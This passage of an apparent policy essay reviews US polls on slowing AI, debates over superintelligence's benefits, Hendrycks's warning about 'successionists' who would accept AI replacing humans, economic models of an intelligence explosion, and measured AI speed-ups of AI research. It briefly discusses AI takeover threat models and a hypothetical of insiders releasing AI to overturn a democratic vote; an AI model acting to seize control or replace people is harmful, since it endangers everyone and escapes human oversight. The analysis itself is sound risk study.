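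| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% want one |
| Data for Progress in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Do you agree with pausing advanced AI until there are guardrails, and banning superintelligence? | More than two-thirds agree |
| AP-NORC in Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, a quarter about right |

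(Apart from the quoted words, the questions are paraphrases.)

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of AI development. 47% chose to slow it down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. This preference is closer to Amodei's position than to Yudkowsky's.

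Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and didn't mention any drawback, which probably raised support. But people still favor caution when the question includes a drawback. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters had to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose developing it carefully (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

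These polls cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, so they can't show whether Häggström's worldwide majority exists. But they suggest that the leading companies lack the public's consent in their own country. Elections may not provide that consent soon, because in Labow's figures 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, more than trust either one.

### Whether more intelligence would solve the problem

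*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) denies that we have good reason to think superintelligence could bring the promised benefits. Everyone quoted so far in this section mostly grants that it could. The paper responds to people who would build AI faster even if the extra energy use worsened climate change, because they think a superintelligence could then fix the climate.

Critics' main argument is that problems such as poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people and many governments to coordinate instead of acting in their own short-term interest. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time, however intelligent the machine looking for one.

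Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the paper denies that intelligence is a single quantity. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are each good at different things, and being brilliant at one kind of thinking doesn't guarantee being useful at another. This leads to a dilemma. Nobody knows how to build a system that is superb at everything, and such a system might need so much computing that its answers came too late. A more limited system might arrive sooner but lack the ability the problem requires.

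The history of smallpox gives the coordination argument some support. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until the 1970s, partly because vaccinating people everywhere took money and cooperation between governments. Amodei himself expects corruption and weak institutions to keep many of AI's health benefits from the poorest people.

But Alzheimer's disease remains uncured because nobody knows how to cure it, not because countries can't agree, and more intelligence might solve that kind of problem. Inventions can also make coordination less necessary. Countries that can't agree to burn less coal may still install solar panels once solar power is cheaper. So the argument is strong against claims that AI will end poverty or war, but much weaker against claims that it will cure diseases, the benefit developers talk about most.

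The paper is also partly outdated. It says there is no good reason to assume that fluency with language can turn into scientific creativity, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 are at least one such reason. Its main example of a risk is climate change, so its verdict that the gamble is unacceptable doesn't show how to weigh cures against the risk of an AI takeover.

Critics can't freely combine this argument with the case for doom, either. If a superintelligence could not get governments to cooperate on the climate, it is fair to ask how it would get control of the world. A pessimist could reasonably reply that harm needs less cooperation than help, since a pathogen can be released without anyone's agreement and ending hunger requires almost everyone to cooperate. But finding a cure for cancer also takes fairly little agreement, so the pessimist would still have to count it as a benefit.

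### Whether narrower systems would be enough

Many of the statement's signatories want AI's benefits but say superintelligence isn't needed to get them. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" and calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". According to Hardin, leading figures are calling for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education.

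AlphaFold and DeepMind's hurricane model already show that AI tools built for a single task can be useful, and such tools are much safer than an agent with its own goals. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins makes no plans, so it would not try to stop anyone from switching it off.

If the signatories are right, the benefit of superintelligence is only what it adds to what safer tools would have achieved. Suppose it would cure cancer in 10 years, and human researchers with specialized AI would take 25. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a cure 15 years sooner would save about 150 million lives. That is an enormous number, but it is smaller than the total enthusiasts tend to use, which includes every life cancer would ever take.

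A specialized tool usually speeds up only one step of research. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, but people still have to decide which protein to study, design a drug, run the experiments and work out why attempts fail. Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in ten years depends on AI doing all of that. Such a system would have to plan for months and keep going after setbacks, which is the same ability that Bensinger and Howe expect to make AI dangerous. Narrower systems would therefore probably give up some of the benefit along with some of the danger.

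AI systems could be much more capable than AlphaFold without being superintelligent, however. The statement would not prohibit systems that did research about as well as good human scientists, and many copies of such a system might deliver most of what Amodei hopes for. It is unclear whether anyone could stop development at that point. The American public might object even to systems at that level. Bryson Gillette also asked about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals, and 56% thought it should never be developed or should wait until people had confirmed that it was safe. Yet 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it.

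### Whose benefits count

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that some influential people at AI companies care about the happiness of future digital minds as well as benefits to people, and might risk human extinction for the sake of that happiness. AI Frontiers published his essay, *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the day after Coxon resigned.

Its target is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. If AI systems could feel and got more pleasure per watt than humans do, the theory might imply that we should give them nearly everything. Hendrycks calls people who think AI should replace humans "successionists" and sorts them into utilitarians, who want more happiness, and accelerationists, who want more intelligence.

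Richard Sutton said human extinction "would be OK" if humans were really holding the universe back. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly told Elon Musk that AI should replace humans, and Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom wrote that a world populated by digital "super-beneficiaries" would have much greater total well-being in the long run. They also described a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources.

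Hendrycks classes Sutton and Page as accelerationists, though, and he says that utilitarians are the greater threat, so the bluntest endorsements of extinction in his essay come from the group that worries him less. His evidence about utilitarians inside the companies is mostly about whom they know, which doesn't establish what any of them would sacrifice for digital minds. For example, Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of major effective altruist organizations who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

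He also cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 5% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. The essay cites no survey to support these figures. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger also said that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, although he listed money and the fear that someone else would build it first as other motives.

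The rest of Hendrycks's argument is inference. He thinks that utilitarians who had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of vast digital happiness would be unlikely to side with humanity. He imagines them releasing AI systems to overturn a democratic vote that kept humans in charge, and wants the public to treat their influence as a "severe insider threat". He doesn't describe anyone who has done this, and he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

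Even a utilitarian who wants a future of blissful digital minds would have good reason to fear the AI that pessimists describe. As Yudkowsky and Soares replied to Sutton, that AI would probably not want a universe full of flourishing minds. Such a utilitarian would want to solve alignment first, and the argument for postponement should appeal to them more than to almost anyone else, because a few decades are negligible compared with billions of years of bliss. Hendrycks's worry applies mainly to someone who already believes that a particular AI is conscious and has the right values.

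Developers' motives matter because outsiders often have to rely on developers' judgment that the benefits are worth the risk. Motives don't change how likely a catastrophe is or how many people a cure would save, but if some developers are counting benefits to beings that don't exist yet, at the expense of people who do, the public has less reason to accept that judgment. Most Americans don't seem inclined to accept it now. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

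## Would AI that improves AI keep getting faster?

This dispute is urgent mostly because people think superintelligence could arrive soon after AI systems take over AI research. Good was sure that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it.

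Research gets harder in almost every field, but AI is unusual because the product can do the research. A company that makes its AI need less computing power can run more copies on the same chips and put them all to work on the next version, whereas better wheat doesn't produce more wheat scientists. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

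### The simplest model

Let *S* be the level of a company's AI software, measured by how much research its AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. If *S* doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Let *R* be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. The model assumes that

*S* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

The exponent *r*, the returns to software research, is the number of times software quality *S* doubles when cumulative research effort *R* doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling *R* quadruples *S*. If *r* is one half, the company has to quadruple *R* to double *S*.

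The model also assumes that AI does all the research, so that *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. Nobody buys more chips.

Suppose *r* is 1 and the company has done 100 units of research so far. It has to do another 100 to double *S*, and then another 200 to double it again. The second doubling takes twice as much research, but the AI now works twice as fast, so it takes the same time. For other values of *r*, *S* doubles whenever *R* grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. The AI still works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the two times:

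time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

This is less than 1 if *r* is above 1, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes three months:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
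| Second | 4.0 months | 3.0 months | 2.7 months |
| Third | 5.4 months | 3.0 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth | 43 months | 3.0 months | 1.1 months |
| All ten together | 13 years | 30 months | 19 months |

AI is improving itself in all three columns, but only the last shows an intelligence explosion. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and a fairly small change in *r* is enough to lengthen the time this takes from a year and a half to more than a decade.

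In the last column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 27.5 months, at which point the software would be infinitely good. Bostrom used a similar curve in *Superintelligence*, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 and becoming infinite at 18. No physical process grows to infinity. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls that in 1960 some researchers fitted the same kind of curve to the world's population, which had been growing faster and faster, and found that it would become infinite by 2026. Something the software model leaves out would have to slow the growth before it became infinite, but we can't tell from the model whether that would happen after two doublings or thirty.

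### Forethought's estimates

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into a model like this is Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from when a company fully automates its AI research, which they take to mean replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking going into its research, but no more chips. They also assume the company never pauses to check whether its models are safe.

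Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much faster software would improve right after the change. Five AI researchers surveyed thought overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. If software accounts for half of progress, software alone would have to improve about 10 times faster. When the same researchers considered each source of speed separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied software would improve 28 times faster. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. Their median is lower than most of these figures because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

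Their estimate of *r* begins with computer vision, the field with the best data, and then makes five adjustments:

| Consideration | Running estimate of *r* |
| --- | --- |
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example with better tools | 4 |
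| The supply of chips for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer make easy discoveries by moving to ever larger machines | 1.7 |
| By about 2030, software would be closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but any of them could easily be off by enough to change the answer. The first doubles *r*. Davidson and Houlden chose 2 as a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, their final figure would have been about 1.0, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

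They allow for this by letting *r* be up to three times higher or lower, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate of a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate is roughly the share of that range above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it deserves as much confidence as the range they chose.

They also assume a limit to how efficient software can become, since no program could run a top scientist's mind on a pocket calculator. They guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, so matching the brain's efficiency would be one large gain. Software could also surpass the brain, for example by learning from more and better material. Altogether, they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements. In the model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero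 there.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. They assumed no new chips, so the real pace could be faster.

In their median case, the acceleration is mild. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and research needs more than thinking, so Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent in the doubling rule by a factor with a median of 0.3. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the simple model. At that rate, progress would take 20 doublings to become twice as fast, but *r* would be falling the whole time and would drop below 1 after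 software had covered a sixth of the distance to its ceiling. Most of the extra speed therefore comes from the initial jump, which is about eightfold. The most dramatic outcomes require both a high *r* and a distant ceiling.

The ceiling is the least reliable input. It includes fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning, which Davidson and Houlden put at 3 to 30 times. A critic asked why it couldn't be 300, or 3 million, since known physics barely constrains it. The reply was that they had asked people with relevant knowledge to guess. Forethought itself calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. The critic worried that a long paper with equations and thousands of simulations looks much better supported than it is, and that seems right. Simulations can show what a set of guesses implies, but they can't make the guesses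 more accurate.

### Other estimates of *r*

Other researchers have estimated *r* from different kinds of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of these estimates with a new one. The last column of the table below applies the simple model's doubling rule to each central estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Central *r* | Range | Second doubling, if the first takes 3 months |
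| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 3.5 months |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.9 months |
| Forethought's adjusted figure | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.7 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.6 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2.2 months |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models rules out a slowdown. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, got 1.07 by comparing two growth rates. The amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing power has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the staff of leading AI companies by about 2.4. The two growth rates cover different periods, and estimates of the first vary by a factor of ten, so the true value is roughly as likely to be below 1 as above it.

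Tadepalli also thinks that a single number leaves out an important distinction. The simple model treats better software as more researchers, which implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does per chip, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks instantly and people have to do the rest, the speed of human work soon limits progress. If AI can do nearly everything but never becomes more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion needs both kinds of progress, each with returns above 1.

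Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli estimates its returns at 3.45, using the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span very noisy evidence. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than better data on everything else combined.

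These calculations are about how a feedback loop would behave once AI did much or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how strong the loop is now. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

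### Experiments need chips

Many AI researchers would object to the simple model because machine learning is an experimental science. The only way to find out whether an idea for a better training method works is to train a model with it, which takes chips as well as researchers. A million brilliant automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

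A research note by Davidson, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), puts this objection in the form economists use. Let *L* be the amount of thinking that goes into research, *K* the computing power available, and *Y* the resulting speed of software progress, all set to 1 today. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is

*Y* = [½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

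The parameter *ρ* (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose *ρ* is −0.2 and *K* stays at 1. As *L* grows, *L*<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks toward zero, so the bracket shrinks toward one half. One half raised to the power 1/(−0.2), or −5, is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. Progress can therefore never be more than 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers the company adds and however clever they are.

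| Research labor (*L*) | Speed of progress (*Y*) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 24 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

The first thousandfold increase in labor makes progress ten times faster, and the next only slightly more than doubles that speed. A 32-fold limit would still allow enormous change, but it would end the acceleration because research effort would stop growing while new ideas kept getting harder to find.

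The limit depends heavily on *ρ*. The limit is about 6 when *ρ* is −0.4, a value that comes from American manufacturing. Estimates of *ρ* from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply limits from about 2 to 100. There is no limit when *ρ* is zero.

Davidson doubts that these figures apply well to AI. Economists usually get them from cases where the ratio of labor to equipment changed by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. The figures also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when the workers become smarter. He thinks a limit below 10 is implausible, mainly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. They could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones.

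Davidson's best argument is that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If better software halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that those grow with the models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow down. That is a good reply, though the number of researchers and the total amount of computing power both grew rapidly in those years, which may have offset the drop in large experiments.

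He concludes that *ρ* for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the shortage of chips would hardly matter early in an explosion but could stop it later. He puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain from software within a year at 10% to 40%.

### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which expresses the same thing as *ρ* on a different scale. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can replace chips without limit, but if it is below 1, there is a maximum speed like the one in the table.

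The elasticity matters because once extra labor stops helping, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Their method relies on the steep fall in the price of computing power relative to researchers' wages over the decade. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per person, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu found that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 suggests that a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

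They then tried counting experiments instead of computing power. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the company's largest model, experiments became more expensive during this period, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The same data then gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. So the data support either an explosion or a severe bottleneck, depending on what counts as an experiment.

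The data are also weak. Companies seldom reveal how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is especially bad for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The two also had to estimate many of the wages from job postings and salary websites, and their staff counts include people who do no research.

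The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They call the result qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, since with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 would still let progress become about 300 times faster. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

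### Where past progress came from

Every estimate of *r* needs a figure for how fast AI software has improved. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviews the evidence, measuring progress by how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen. Published estimates of the yearly fall, including their margins of error, range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. The essay's best guess is a factor of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

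Some earlier estimates of *r* for language models assumed growth of only 3 times a year. Since *r* is a ratio of growth rates, replacing 3 with 10 would roughly double it and make an explosion look much more likely.

But the author also noticed that GPT-2 is fairly similar in design to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. This is odd because, if efficiency improved 10 times a year, the software behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Better training data is probably part of the explanation. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models. An early example of learning from another model is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT and needed 3% of the computing power.

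The rest may come from innovations that work better at larger scales. One group of researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If the trend continued up to the size of recent large models, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Two innovations of this kind accounted for most of the measured gain between the old LSTMs and modern transformers.

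A company that takes a design from 2017 and trains it with a thousand times more computing power will appear to have made rapid software progress, even if its researchers discovered nothing. Estimates of *r* count this apparent progress as a result of research. If the number of chips stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too, and automated researchers would have to find new ideas that worked at the existing scale. The true *r* would then be lower than the estimates.

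It isn't clear how much lower. The largest experiments behind the 20,000 figure were about a hundred thousand times smaller than the models it describes, so the trend may not hold for models that large. AI also kept improving during a recent year in which training runs hardly grew, so the improvement came from something other than larger scale, possibly better data. If better data is the main source of progress, AI systems might be able to produce it themselves.

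The author ended up thinking an explosion was less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year. That is within Davidson's range of 10% to 40% for almost the same event, even though the two write on opposite sides of this question.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is more skeptical. He considers it an extraordinary claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he argues that it needs much better evidence than anyone has offered.

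He compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live near the surface, and later ones take hours or days. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He says replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

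Ideas do get harder to find, but that doesn't settle the question, because the simple model already includes it. They get harder to find at every value of *r* in the table of doubling times, including the values at which progress accelerates. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how both can happen together. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 21 times in all, while the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. Companies therefore needed about 18 times as much research to keep up the pace, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 doublings of output by about four doublings of research gives an *r* of about 5, meaning that chips improved far faster than the research got harder. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, and nothing else had been in short supply, progress would have accelerated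 sharply.

Other things usually are in short supply, and Thorstad is more persuasive here. A program can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of a job becomes instant and the last tenth stays the same, the whole job is only ten times faster. Mines, power plants and chip factories would be hard to speed up a thousandfold overnight. Checking the results could also become a bottleneck. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the possible limits on growth, and notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one come sooner.

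People who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion can point out that improving software doesn't require new mines or factories. But their argument then depends on how much AI could improve using only the chips it already has, a question Whitfill and Wu couldn't answer.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the things engineers measure. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The examples from games are weaker evidence than they seem, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance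 that consistently grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, now looks like one.

The same doubt applies to the simple model's assumption that doubling the software doubles the research. In the online discussion *rebooting the singularity*, a reader objects that two copies of an AI are not like two human researchers, who bring different training and ideas. Doubling a model's thinking time doesn't double the quality of its answers either. If research grew more slowly than *S*, *r* would have to be well above 1 for progress to accelerate.

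David Chalmers argued that growth would continue because an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose lead over an average person in intelligence was small compared with his lead in design ability, since he designed a computer and an average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

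### How long the acceleration would have to last

Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may do little to slow research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. The argument that AI would destroy humanity depends on AI becoming capable enough to defeat people, and nobody knows how far beyond human ability that is. Thorstad's objections make it unlikely that AI would get that capable quickly if the gap is large, but AI could still cross a small gap quickly even if progress slowed.

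Suppose *r* is only 0.7, so there is no intelligence explosion, but full automation makes software progress eight times faster at the start. In the simple model, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. Each doubling then takes about a third longer than the one before, and after seven doublings progress is back to its old pace. By then the software is 128 times better, in less than eight months instead of the 21 months it would have taken at the old pace. Someone who is sure that *r* is below 1 can therefore still expect a sudden leap, provided that AI can take over the research.

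## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

No company has fully automated its AI research, so nobody has observed the case that these models describe. But AI companies now publish figures on how much their AI systems help their researchers, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic let an outside evaluator study its internal data.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The share had been a few percent before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

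Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity and ignores quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. A researcher at METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues, and suppose AI helps only with the code. In the simplest economic model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work:

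√8 × √1 ≈ 2.8

So each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done.

The simplest model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The answer hardly changes with other values:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
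| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding once they have plenty of code. If they produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they are coding 23 times faster and can spend the saved hours on other work. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from spending more hours coding, and AI accounts for less of it.

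All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they were allowed to use AI. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered with before. One programmer who works with agents said he could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as ever. Suppose AI makes code 1.5 times as long for the same work, and half of what remains after adjusting for that has almost no value. Then eight times as much code amounts to about 2.7 times as much useful code, and output per person rises only 1.6-fold.

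Research also needs chips, which better coding does not supply. By one rough rule, if the supply of chips stays the same, the pace of AI progress grows as researchers' output to the power 0.55. If eight times the code raises researchers' output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8, AI progress might therefore be 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. The inputs are guesses, but only very unusual ones would make progress close to eight times as fast.

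### Asking the researchers

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average answer in informal polls on Slack was about 12 times.

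People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

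An experiment that made people do some of their tasks without AI would be better evidence, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the study would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers. It believes AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

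### Tasks with a clear score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The faster version must pass the same checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up in real training. It is better evidence of how quickly the models have improved at this kind of work.

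METR's time horizons, which cover a much wider range of mostly software tasks, have also grown quickly. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a month of full-time work, roughly 170 hours, in less than ten months.

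A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so a company cannot rely much on its work unless someone can tell which results are wrong. The tasks also favor AI, because developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognize success automatically.

METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

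OpenAI has looked at how its agents do on its researchers' real work. It announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a great deal with the type of task:

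| Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents, October 2026 | Completed without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
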